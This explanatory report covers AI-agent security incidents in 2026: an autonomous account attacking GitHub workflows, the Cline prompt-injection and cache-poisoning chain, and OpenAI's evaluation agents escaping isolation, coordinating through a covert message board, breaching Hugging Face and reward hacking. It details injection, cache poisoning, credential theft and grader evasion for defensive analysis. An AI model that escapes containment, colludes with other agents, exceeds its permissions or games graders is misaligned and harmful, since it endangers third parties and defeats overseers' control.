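The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, and it asked for cryptocurrency donations. It is unclear how much a person steered it, and Cohen (2026), of Pillar Security, calls it "autonomous or semi-autonomous". Datadog, one of the targets, recovered a log of the account's activity showing 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments between 27 February and 2 March.

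In most of its attacks, the account looked for older mistakes rather than using prompt injection. Robinson (2026) describes these mistakes in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, a warning for the Open Source Security Foundation. Some workflows ran a stranger's code with privileged access. Others inserted a branch name or file name into a shell command, so a stranger could hide a command in the name. Maintainers have known about these flaws for years, but an automated attacker can search for them with little effort and keep trying. The account made six attempts over 18 hours on awesome-go, a popular list of software written in the Go language. The first four failed, but it eventually stole a token with permission to change the repository.

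Published counts of the successful attacks differ, even within a single report. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), written for the security company StepSecurity, gives at least four, at least six and five in different places. Its closing list supports a count of five among the seven repositories targeted. Code definitely ran at awesome-go and at Akri, a cloud-computing project, and an attacker took over the repository of Trivy, a widely used security scanner. Sharma lists a Datadog scanner and a Microsoft project as likely successes. Datadog later confirmed that the attacker had run code in its workflow. The evidence for the Microsoft project is a step that took more than two and a half minutes when it should have finished almost instantly.

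Of the other two targets, RustPython ran part of a hidden command before an encoding error made it fail, and the ambient-code project's AI reviewer refused to cooperate. Cohen's count of three confirmed cases of code execution leaves out Datadog and Microsoft.

Trivy suffered by far the most damage. According to Sharma, the attacker used a stolen access token to make the repository private, replace it with an empty one and delete years of releases. The Hacker News reported that the attacker also published two malicious versions of Trivy's extension for the VS Code editor. These versions used developers' own AI coding tools to steal credentials, according to Cohen's *Hackerbot-Claw* (2026).

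It is far from certain that hackerbot-claw stole the token. BoostSecurity Labs' *MegaGame10418* describes another account that exploited the same Trivy workflow about five hours before the campaign began. A timeline from Trivy's audit logs, relayed by Robert, shows that someone used the stolen token around midday on 27 February, about 15 hours before hackerbot-claw opened its own pull request to Trivy. Trivy's lead maintainer thinks the same attacker was probably behind both accounts. Even so, an autonomous agent may not have carried out the theft that led to the worst damage.

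The damage continued after February. Aqua Security, which runs Trivy, reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that it replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attacker used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub action to code that stole secrets from CI jobs. More than 10,000 workflows refer to that action, according to BoostSecurity Labs' *20 Days Later*.

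Hackerbot-claw also tried prompt injection four times, and Claude refused each time. At ambient-code, the account opened a pull request that replaced CLAUDE.md with instructions to vandalise the project's front page, push the change and post a false approval. The workflow was badly configured because it used the privileged trigger, had write access and let anybody start it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the attack and posted a warning instead. A second pull request presented similar instructions as the project's review guidelines, with the same result. If Claude had obeyed, the limits on its tools would have stopped it from changing files, but it could still have posted the false approval because its job was to comment.

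The other two attempts were issues aimed at a Claude agent that assigns Datadog's bug reports to teams. In one, the attacker told the agent to label every open issue, and in the other, to edit the file that lists code owners. Claude ignored both and sorted the reports as usual. Hamsen and colleagues add that a successful injection would not have given the attacker sensitive secrets or a way to add code to the repository.

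The refusals at ambient-code are encouraging, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed planted CLAUDE.md files in GitInject's tests, while its successor, Sonnet 4.6, did not follow the instructions planted at ambient-code. But hackerbot-claw's instructions were crude. In both Datadog issues, it told the agent outright to ignore its previous instructions, and even its disguised version at ambient-code asked a reviewer to commit changes, which is unusual for review guidelines. Isbarov and colleagues used a file that said only that another team handled certain security checks. This is much harder to recognise as an attack, and they did not test Sonnet 4.6.

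## How can a job with few permissions lead to stolen release credentials?

Cache poisoning can let a job expose a credential it never held. This probably happened at Cline, whose editor extension had about five million installs. In February 2026, somebody used a stolen npm token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. The token was probably stolen through an agent that sorted bug reports and had no access to it.

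Cline added the agent on 21 December 2025. It ran on Claude Code Action, which by default works only for people with write access, but the maintainers had opened it to everyone. According to the company's account, Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), the agent could also run shell commands. The workflow put each issue's title into the prompt, which left the agent open to prompt injection. Rizwan calls this setup "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

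Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw and described it in *Clinejection*, tried the attack on a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted command every time. The job had few permissions, though. Its GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues but not change code, and Khan notes that the only secret directly exposed was the API key for Claude. Judging by the permissions alone, the worst result would have been a stolen API key and some vandalised issues.

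### The shared cache

The permissions in a GitHub workflow file did not cover the cache. GitHub explains in its reform proposal, *Help Us Improve GitHub Actions Cache Isolation*, that it automatically gave every run a cache credential, whatever the workflow's permissions. A job could use this credential even if its workflow never mentioned caching.

Workflows that run on the same branch or tag also share a cache, according to GitHub's *Dependency caching*. Cline's triage job and its nightly release job both ran on the default branch, so they shared one. Willison's summary, also titled *Clinejection* (2026), attributes the problem to both workflows using the same cache key, the name under which a job stores and finds an entry. But Khan and Rizwan both describe a broader problem, in which sharing the branch was enough. A reviewer could therefore have read the whole triage workflow without finding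 a line that connected it to the release.

The nightly job restored the project's installed packages from the cache by looking for an entry with the expected name. That name did not identify the job that had stored the files. The nightly job also had the secrets for publishing Cline, so altered packages could run where those secrets were available. Cline's production release job did not use the cache.

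GitHub does not let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage job lacked permission to delete one. However, GitHub itself removes old entries when a repository's cache exceeds its size limit, 10 GB by default. Once an entry is gone, a job can store different files under the same name.

GitHub used to check the limit once a day, but *New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy* (2025) announced hourly checks from November 2025. Khan and Rizwan both say that GitHub now removes entries immediately. GitHub's announcement of 20 November (2025), the date Khan gives for the change, describes the removal as automatic but gives no interval. The difference matters little here because even an hour is much shorter than the day between nightly releases. The more frequent checks made a replacement more practical but did not guarantee one.

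The chain depended on trust at four points, and only the first involved AI. The agent acted on a title written by a stranger, GitHub let any job on the default branch write to the cache, the nightly job ran whatever it restored, and the package registries accepted anyone with a valid token.

The narrow permissions gave some protection. Rizwan reports that nobody compromised the source code, and the triage job had no permission to push any. But the intruder could change what users installed without touching the source code.

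### Nightly tokens that could publish production releases

Many projects publish a nightly version for people who want to test the latest changes and a production version for everyone else. Cline may have given its nightly job separate credentials that were meant to be less valuable, but Khan explains why this would have made no difference.

Cline distributes its editor extension through Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, a registry that other editors use. Both registries tie a publishing token to the publisher rather than to a particular extension. The same publisher account owned Cline's nightly and production extensions, so a token for one could publish the other. On npm, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline released the nightly and production versions of its command-line program under the same package name, so a token limited to that package could still publish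 both.

After the disclosure, Cline told Khan that its production release process required a maintainer's approval, which had reduced the exposure. But that approval applied only to Cline's own workflow. Someone with a copied token could still publish directly to the registry, which is how the altered version came out.

Khan recommended publishing nightly versions under a separate package name and a separate publisher account, with credentials that work only there. Anyone who stole a nightly token could then harm people who had chosen nightly versions, but not the much larger group on production releases.

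### From the first report to the altered release

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. Khan tried to reach Cline three more times, the last on 7 February, and received only a ticket number. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

Cline also began replacing its publishing credentials that day. It replaced the two marketplace tokens correctly, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Rizwan says the team checked its work on npm's page for the organisation's tokens. The page showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one.

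On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline, and Khan passed the warning on to Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every old token. It later told Khan that it should have investigated the warning more carefully.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release 14 minutes later, according to the times in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., so the altered one was live for about eight hours. The package had around 90,000 downloads a week. If these were spread evenly, there would have been about 4,300 in those eight hours, including any downloads of older versions.

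Cline compared the altered package with the previous release and found that the main program was byte-for-byte identical. Apart from the version number, the only change was an added installation script, which npm ran automatically at the time. The script installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that users had not asked for.

Cline said the package posed no security risk, and its advisory rated the incident as low severity. This is a fair description of the known harm to users, although OpenClaw's presence on a computer is still a concern because it can run commands and access files, as Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out. The rating is a poor guide to how serious the failure was, since whoever held the token could have put almost anything in the package.

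Misuse of the two marketplace tokens could have caused far more damage, because many users' editors install extension updates automatically. The nightly jobs that seem to have leaked the npm token ran alongside other jobs that held the marketplace tokens, and Cline did not replace the marketplace tokens until 9 February. Cline's audit traced every extension release to an authorised run, so nobody used these tokens to publish, but someone may have copied them.

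Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, made a similar mistake after malicious packages leaked company credentials in May 2026. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the company believed it had replaced every affected credential but had missed one. Somebody used that credential to copy all the company's repositories and demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs did not pay.

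### How the intruder probably got in

The npm token was exposed, it stayed active after 9 February, and somebody used it to publish version 2.3.0. How that person obtained it has only been inferred, though the inference is reasonable.

The best evidence comes from Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), an investigation that used a security tool built on Claude Code. Bargury searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January, 12 days before Khan's disclosure. The issue's title contained instructions for Cline's triage agent. The account that opened the issue had a name similar to that of GitHub's automation, and within minutes it closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

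The instructions closely resembled ones that Khan had tried in early January on the copy of Cline's repository. Khan confirmed to Bargury that this copy was public, and Bargury concludes that the intruder probably found the attack by watching Khan's activity on GitHub. If so, the intruder did not get the idea from the February disclosure. Snyk writes that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after the disclosure, but Cline had removed the workflow by then. An intruder who got in through the triage agent must have done so before the removal and kept the token.

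Cline's nightly release jobs failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February. Khan recognised a trace typical of a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had written and released publicly, which suggests that somebody had poisoned the cache. Khan called the triage agent the most obvious way in, but could not tell whether the attacker had used it.

No published record connects the January issue to the theft of the token, or the account that opened the issue to the February release. The issue contained instructions for the agent to fetch code, which Bargury could not recover. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done with the cache but does not identify the run that leaked the token. The order of events fits the theory well, and no source offers a competing one. But the technique was public and other people were looking for flaws of this kind, so a different intruder could have been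 responsible.

Bargury also concludes that the intruder was a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws for rewards. The same account had tested a repository that the software company New Relic had set up, and the altered Cline package did little harm. This evidence is weaker, because someone with worse intentions might also start with a harmless package.

### Which links Cline's repairs cut

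Cline removed the AI triage workflows and says any future automation will be read-only, with no shell. This blocks the route the intruder probably used, but not other ways of getting code to run on the default branch, such as a workflow that builds a stranger's pull request with privileged access.

Cline also stopped using the cache in every workflow that handles publishing credentials. This is the strongest of the fixes for cache poisoning because it works regardless of how the attacker got in or who can write to the cache. It adds a few minutes to each release. GitHub now tells users to treat restored files as untrusted input, which is difficult in a job that has to run them.

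Because the token replacement failed, Cline now tests whether the old credential still works, or matches its fingerprint, instead of relying on a management page. If it had done this on 9 February, the token would have been useless by the 17th.

Cline has also stopped keeping long-lived npm tokens. Its release job now proves its identity to npm through a standard called OpenID Connect (OIDC) and gets a short-lived credential for publishing. Such a credential would be useless to a thief who kept it for weeks, as the intruder apparently did with Cline's token. Each release also carries a signed record of the workflow run and source code it came from, so a package published from elsewhere would lack the proper record.

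OIDC doesn't protect a release job that restores poisoned files. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in about six minutes. TanStack was already using OIDC, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The attacker, who didn't need an AI agent, used a misconfigured `pull_request_target` workflow to poison the cache that the release job later restored. Code from the cache then took the short-lived credential from the runner's memory during the job.

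InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that no npm token was stolen at TanStack. The malicious packages had valid signed records because they came from TanStack's release workflow. Outside researchers noticed them within about 20 minutes, partly because the malware had broken some tests. TanStack then disabled its caches, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. A project that moved to OIDC, as Cline did, but kept restoring a shared cache in its release job would still have had the weakness that TanStack's attacker used.

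Cline's list of completed repairs does not include separate publisher accounts or package names for nightly releases, which Khan recommended. Rizwan says only that Cline is reviewing all its automation credentials. Unless Cline has adopted Khan's recommendation, someone with a stolen nightly marketplace token could still publish the production extension.

### What GitHub has changed

Since 26 June 2026, GitHub has given a job read-only access to the default branch's cache if someone without write access to the repository can trigger it, whether through `pull_request_target` or another trigger (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). Anyone can open an issue in a public repository, so a triage job like Cline's could no longer store altered packages for the nightly release. The job would still run, but without saving to the cache. It also could not fill the cache to push out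 older entries, which makes the faster removal rule much less useful to an outsider.

The rule depends on the event that starts a job, not on what the job reads. GitHub still lets scheduled jobs write to the default branch's cache, along with jobs started by a code push or a manual run. If a project switches its triage agent from handling issues individually to handling them in a nightly batch, the agent reads the same text from strangers, but its job can write to the cache again. More generally, trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* notes that an attacker who can influence a trusted job can still use it to reach the cache.

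According to the same analysis, GitHub's announcement covers its hosted service but doesn't mention Enterprise Server, the version companies run themselves. The analysis also found no documented audit-log event for creating a cache entry. GitHub's list of cache entries shows when each was created but not which job created it, so a poisoned entry can look the same as a legitimate one.

GitHub has not announced a return to daily removal. Since November 2025, repository owners have been able to pay for a cache larger than 10 GB, and in January 2026 GitHub limited each repository to 200 cache uploads a minute. *Rate limiting for actions cache entries* (2026) gives system stability, not security, as the reason for the limit.

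*Help Us Improve GitHub Actions Cache Isolation* proposes a more direct remedy, a setting that would let a workflow or job declare whether it may write to the cache, only read it, or not use it at all. GitHub suggests the last option for workflows that run agents. Existing workflows would keep write access unless their maintainers changed the setting. One participant in the discussion objected that read-only access is not enough for a release job, because a nightly build with write access could still poison the files the release job restores. The participant advised that release jobs not restore caches written by other jobs, which is close to the fix Cline had already made.

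## What happened when OpenAI's agents shared a package store?

OpenAI's package store connected thousands of agents that the company meant to keep apart, much as Cline's shared cache connected a job that strangers could influence with one that published software. No outsider was steering the agents. They found the connection while looking for ways to finish training and test tasks, and between May and July 2026 they used it to exchange messages, reach the internet and take over parts of two companies' systems.

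Most of the evidence about OpenAI's side comes from its own technical report. Two outside accounts also cover July. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack on its systems, and two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators had about 1,300 agent transcripts, which they analysed largely with other AI agents, and OpenAI could redact non-public details. For May and June, OpenAI's own account is almost the only evidence, although the company says it engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

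### One store for many sandboxes

OpenAI's sandboxes shared one copy of Artifactory and, in many cases, one credential for it. OpenAI wanted this proxy to limit direct contact with the internet and make package installation more reliable. Sharing a credential is also easy to justify if it seems to allow only package installation.

But the design put a lot of trust in one program, Artifactory, which could contact the internet on behalf of almost any sandbox and supplied packages and container images that other jobs would run. It also gave the sandboxes a place to leave things for one another. According to METR, Artifactory doesn't isolate its users' activity, so agents could see what others had fetched. The minimal permissions needed to install packages also let an agent create directories in the cache.

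Agents in separate containers could leave messages for each other through ordinary download requests. Some agents requested web pages with made-up names, and Artifactory stored those names in its cache, where other agents could read them.

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls this a classic isolation failure, because agents that were supposed to be isolated could all reach one component with network access. That is fair, and the agents' work made the design riskier. Artifactory, a large, complicated program, sat between the agents and the internet, and many of them were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had also turned off the filters that normally block such work.

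### From a missing file to an administrator account

In the earliest case OpenAI has found, agents had written a file to Artifactory by 20 April. The events that led to the messages began on 8 May, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so it tried to make Artifactory fetch the documents. This technique, called server-side request forgery (SSRF), makes a service send a network request that the requester could not send itself. The attempt failed, but it left a file in the store.

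On 12 May another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have a copy, so it left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, agents probing the store began to find notes like this, and over time they added their own. OpenAI calls the result a message board. The agents built it using the shared credential that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, without exploiting any flaw.

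On 26 May, agents used SSRF to reach the internet through Artifactory, partly thanks to information on the board. An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access at about the same time. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI then disallowed the access. If so, the measure failed, because OpenAI's own chronology lists further requests from agents through Artifactory on 4 June.

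Also on 26 May, other agents misused WebCache, the official route to the web. They found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had exposed publicly, and used them to create a repository on the site and set up a small program there that relayed requests elsewhere. WebCache was meant for fetching web content, but it passed on the requests that made these changes. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity contributed to the July intrusion.

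In June the agents moved from using Artifactory to attacking it. On 12 June one of them got Artifactory to send a request to its own internal interface, which responded. On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights by exploiting an old function for renewing login tokens, which accepted a forged token with an invalid signature and returned a valid administrator token. The agents first needed a legitimate credential, and the shared one was enough.

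The agents created two administrator accounts and installed plugins, and by 29 June they could run their own commands on the server. Jobs that had permission to install packages now controlled the program that supplied packages to everyone else. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage. Staff who investigated the next day found an unauthorised account and the plugins, and took the store offline. On 6 July OpenAI started a rebuilt copy, which it told METR had an empty cache. It also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions, restricted the requests agents could make and reported the token flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's developer.

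### Messages in the rebuilt store

These repairs dealt with the routes OpenAI knew about, but the sandboxes still shared a store that could reach the internet.

Removing the shared credential didn't separate the agents either, apparently because Artifactory allowed some access without one. OpenAI says that anyone could read parts of the cache anonymously, and that on 9 July Artifactory issued anonymous access tokens valid for a year. The Hacker News reports in *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) that JFrog's release notes describe several vulnerabilities that become critical in combination if anonymous access is on. The setting is off by default, and JFrog advises against enabling it in production.

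OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. METR reports that the company launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. The first transcripts METR saw begin around 21:00 UTC. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached a public bug tracker through the rebuilt Artifactory.

Later that day the agents set up a new message board, writing their messages as directory names in the cache rather than in files. OpenAI puts the first message at 16:01 UTC, but METR dates the main board to about 23:00 and a less important one, elsewhere in Artifactory, to about five hours before that. METR says the agent that founded the main board had discovered about seven hours earlier that it could create directories, so OpenAI may have counted one of that agent's tests as the first message.

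By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Files were too long for one directory name, so agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces, each with its own entry. OpenAI later copied about 20 million entries from this part of the cache, and around 1.2 million of them were messages or pieces of files. From a first look, METR had the impression that fewer than 5% of the rest came from ordinary package use.

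An agent normally loses what it has learned when its run ends, but on the board it could leave that information for others. For example, the founder gave a file of its findings to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent later coordinated hundreds of others.

On 9 July one agent gained root access, or full control, on the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox. It then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls refused the connection, so it went through Artifactory instead. The controls blocked direct connections even from an agent that had broken out of its container, but they made an exception for the package store.

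The agents also gained access to systems outside OpenAI that day. One was a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had set up for CyberGym, a benchmark similar to ExploitGym. In Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026), Modal says the customer had left the sandbox open, which let anyone on the internet run code there. The sandbox gave the agents more flexible internet access than Artifactory could. They also found a leaked login for an account at an artifact storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and used the account to store files and stolen credentials.

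### Five days in July

The agents turned to Hugging Face because they thought it might hold material related to their test. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. METR found that most of the agents seemed more interested in learning how the automated grader worked so that they could fool it.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the site, and posted the credentials on the message board. Early the next morning, the agent uploaded a dataset that exploited the way Hugging Face's servers process uploads. The dataset file referred to files on the server, and the server returned their contents, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. Within half an hour those credentials were on the message board too.

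That afternoon an agent used a second flaw to run commands. Hugging Face's software evaluated part of a dataset's configuration as code, without a sandbox. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes two ways of running code, but OpenAI says the first technique only disclosed files. Either way, a machine that held valuable credentials was processing files from strangers, a mistake familiar from CI.

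Agents ran code on 41 of these dataset-processing workers. From one worker, they gained root access to its host machine, then used stolen credentials to move further into Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters, the groups of machines that run its containers. They gained administrator-equivalent access in one cluster and created a container with control over its host machine in another. OpenAI says the agents went from running code on a single worker to this level of access in under 13 hours.

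METR estimates that about 700 agents joined the attack, although a single agent could have found each flaw. The share of board users who took part rose from about 20% to over 90% after the first server disclosed its files.

On the evening of 12 July, agents used a stolen key to connect the Modal sandbox to Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which employees use to reach internal systems. This got them past the network restrictions around Hugging Face's source code, and early on 13 July they downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access that day. The attack had already slowed, because many of the agents, including its main coordinators, had stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs, but doesn't know what it was.

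Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), a replay of the attack, contains 17,613 reconstructed actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the daily figures:

| Date in July 2026 | Reconstructed actions |
|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 |
| 10 | 1,135 |
| 11 | 7,677 |
| 12 | 3,892 |
| 13 | 1,130 |

Some of these actions took place outside Hugging Face. *Dead drops in public* (SC Media, 2026), a sponsored article by a security vendor, reports that Hugging Face combined its own logs with agent logs recovered from the outside sandbox. The first two days of the combined logs mostly cover the agents' preparations. The vendor separately found 544 objects that the agents had left in two public repositories on 11 and 12 July, including tools, command output and stolen files.

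Press accounts have confused this chronology. The agent's two and a half days in Hugging Face's systems were part of the attack, and its 17,600 actions began before it got there. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) wrongly places those actions after the two and a half days. Two months passed between the first note in Artifactory and the first theft of credentials from a Hugging Face server. Other accounts describe the whole escape as taking about an hour, but only some individual steps were that fast.

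### A replaced image and a draft pull request

Some agents looked for information about the grader, while others tried to change the test. Each ExploitGym agent had to break into a target program running in a separate container. Many targets couldn't be exploited in the required way, so agents built weakened versions and tried to get OpenAI's systems to run those instead.

From 9 July, the agents attacked Artifactory's cache of container images. Artifactory keeps a local copy of each image it fetches from an outside registry, stored under the image's name. OpenAI says the agents used a previously unknown flaw, later numbered CVE-2026-66384, that made Artifactory interpret one request in two ways. Artifactory fetched an image from the agents' account at Organization 1 but stored it under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. Anyone who later requested the trusted image could have received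 the agents' version.

This is cache poisoning, as at Cline, but by a different route. Cline's cache accepted files from any job on the main branch, whereas Artifactory was supposed to ensure that a trusted name led to the right image. An ordinary company's release job could also start from a poisoned image, which would then run alongside the release credentials.

OpenAI confirmed that the replacement reached the cache but found no sign that any other job downloaded or ran it. METR describes agents with little budget left volunteering to crash their own targets, hoping the system would restart the targets from the poisoned cache. METR never saw this work and thinks it may have been impossible, because the targets might not have come from that cache. OpenAI, however, says that if its system had created or restarted a target container, it could have fetched the replacement and run it automatically.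 OpenAI's view is probably the better guide, because OpenAI knows its own infrastructure and METR didn't have time to check this point.

The agents also reached Hugging Face's CI. On 13 July they used a stolen authentication key to change a private source repository and open a draft pull request. That started the repository's CI workflow, which ran code the agents had added to contact an outside machine. Attackers use this kind of signal, called a beacon, to confirm that their code has run. METR says the agent gave the change a harmless-looking and inaccurate description.

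The usual protections against strangers' forks would probably have done little here, because the agents had write access and could act as insiders. OpenAI says the pull request was closed and the branch deleted without a merge, a release or a deployment to production. It doesn't say what credentials the CI job held.

### Administrator access at OpenAI

Also on 13 July, agents took over the rebuilt Artifactory. It unpacked data from packages for the Ruby programming language before checking that this was safe. Agents exploited this flaw to run code on the server and steal the key it used to sign administrator tokens. With a copy of that key, an agent could make itself an administrator at any time, even if staff had deleted every unauthorised account.

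Underhill's report on OpenAI's Black Hat talk says this flaw led to the Hugging Face attack. The dates in OpenAI's later report rule that out, because the agents exploited the flaw on the last day of the intrusion and had been reaching the internet through other weaknesses in Artifactory since 8 July.

On 19 July, six days after the key was stolen, agents running a different internal model in a separate evaluation run found the key material in the Artifactory cache, along with token-forging code that earlier agents had left there. They used both to regain administrator access.

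Agents also escaped from an Artifactory container that day by adapting a published attack on a Linux flaw. They gained root access to the machine running the container, then administrator access to a Kubernetes cluster in OpenAI's research environment.

On one machine, the agents found access tokens for the research environment's CI platform. They also read 956 secrets from a cloud service that stores credentials, including Artifactory's master keys and credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the agents used the access they had gained to create public entry points that may have exposed a small part of its internal research systems to the internet. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents altered any software builds with the CI tokens. The theft was still serious, because such tokens may let someone start or change builds, depending on the tokens' permissions.

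At 17:34 UTC an agent finally solved an ExploitGym task by exploiting the target program. Three minutes later, after an alert earlier in the day, OpenAI's staff began shutting down the evaluation. Over the following hours they disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from this research environment.

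Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files at Organization 1. When they warned Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory during its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

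JFrog fixed the Artifactory flaws in version 7.161. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) counts eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in the release notes.

### The extent of the damage

According to OpenAI, the agents took source code from Hugging Face, as well as credentials for databases, cloud services, the VPN and the company's internal messaging system. They also copied rows from private datasets and a private 731 MB CyberGym file, and put some of the private data in public repositories, partly in encrypted form.

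Other companies' customers were affected too. The Hacker News reports that the agents used exposed credentials for four accounts on four services. They used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read data from the other two. Modal says neither its platform nor the isolation between its customers was breached. OpenAI found no effect on Organization 1 beyond the one user account.

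OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or how its products worked. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or Spaces (small hosted applications). It also checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. For anyone who downloads software or models from Hugging Face, these are the most important findings, because a compromised release could have spread the damage to many other organisations.

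The absence of an unauthorised package doesn't show that nobody had write access, as Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents did have it: they changed a private repository and got Hugging Face's CI to run their code. At OpenAI, they put a false image in the cache under a trusted name. It didn't run because, as far as OpenAI can tell, no job requested it.

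## Why do agents go beyond their task, and is the fault in the model or the containment?

OpenAI attributes the July incident to an unlucky combination of unsolvable tasks, a model trained to keep trying, and messages from other agents that drew it away from its assigned goal. It also describes an older problem in how it trains models, which probably explains why the models began looking for forbidden routes.

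### What the training rewarded

OpenAI trains its agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader checks only the result, an agent that cheats to produce it earns the same reward as one that does the task properly. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

OpenAI reviewed the training records of the models involved and found examples of agents going beyond their task, including two in which the agent earned a reward. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test with inputs but not see. It found a flaw that let it write files where the original was kept, used the flaw to get at the program, and copied the program into its answer. The other had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a mock social media site that had no way to set the time. It discovered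 that its browser had root privileges, took full control of the machine and changed the time.

Neither task was a hacking exercise, nor were the spreadsheet and protein-database tasks that first led agents to misuse Artifactory in May. An agent in CI could easily end up in a similar position, for example if someone asks it to fix a test that fails because an outside service is down.

Most of the cheating OpenAI found was milder, such as looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI points out that users sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut, so it is hard to decide during training which shortcuts to punish.

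During one of the training runs behind the main model, agents probed off-limits infrastructure more and more often. The rewards may have been teaching them to do this, or the model may have been getting better at finding ways to reach it. To distinguish between these explanations, OpenAI would need to train a comparable model without those rewards, and it hasn't reported doing so.

The model was also in training while the first message board and the route to the internet through Artifactory were open, so some of what it did in July may have been a habit it learned in that environment, and less of a general tendency than it appears.

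### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Some of the 198 may be very hard. But METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw, which would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well over 198. Either the estimate is too high or some models got the right answer in an unintended way. The second is quite possible, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained the answer, a string of characters called a flag.

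Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, yet much of what the agents did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get around it.

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when it let them reason for longer. It concludes that hard tasks and long runs make agents more likely to use forbidden methods. This is plausible, but the figures show only a correlation. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, so agents with unsolvable tasks run for longer and have more time to come across the board. A bigger reasoning budget also gives agents more time. The figures could therefore mean that agents grow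 more willing to break rules as they get stuck, or that they were always willing and needed time to find a way.

The transcripts are better evidence of a cause than the counts are. The agent that started the main board first concluded that the flaw it was supposed to use could never reveal the flag, and only then considered asking other agents for help. A model's written reasoning is not a fully reliable record of why it acts, but METR saw this order of events often enough to treat impossible tasks as one cause of the cheating.

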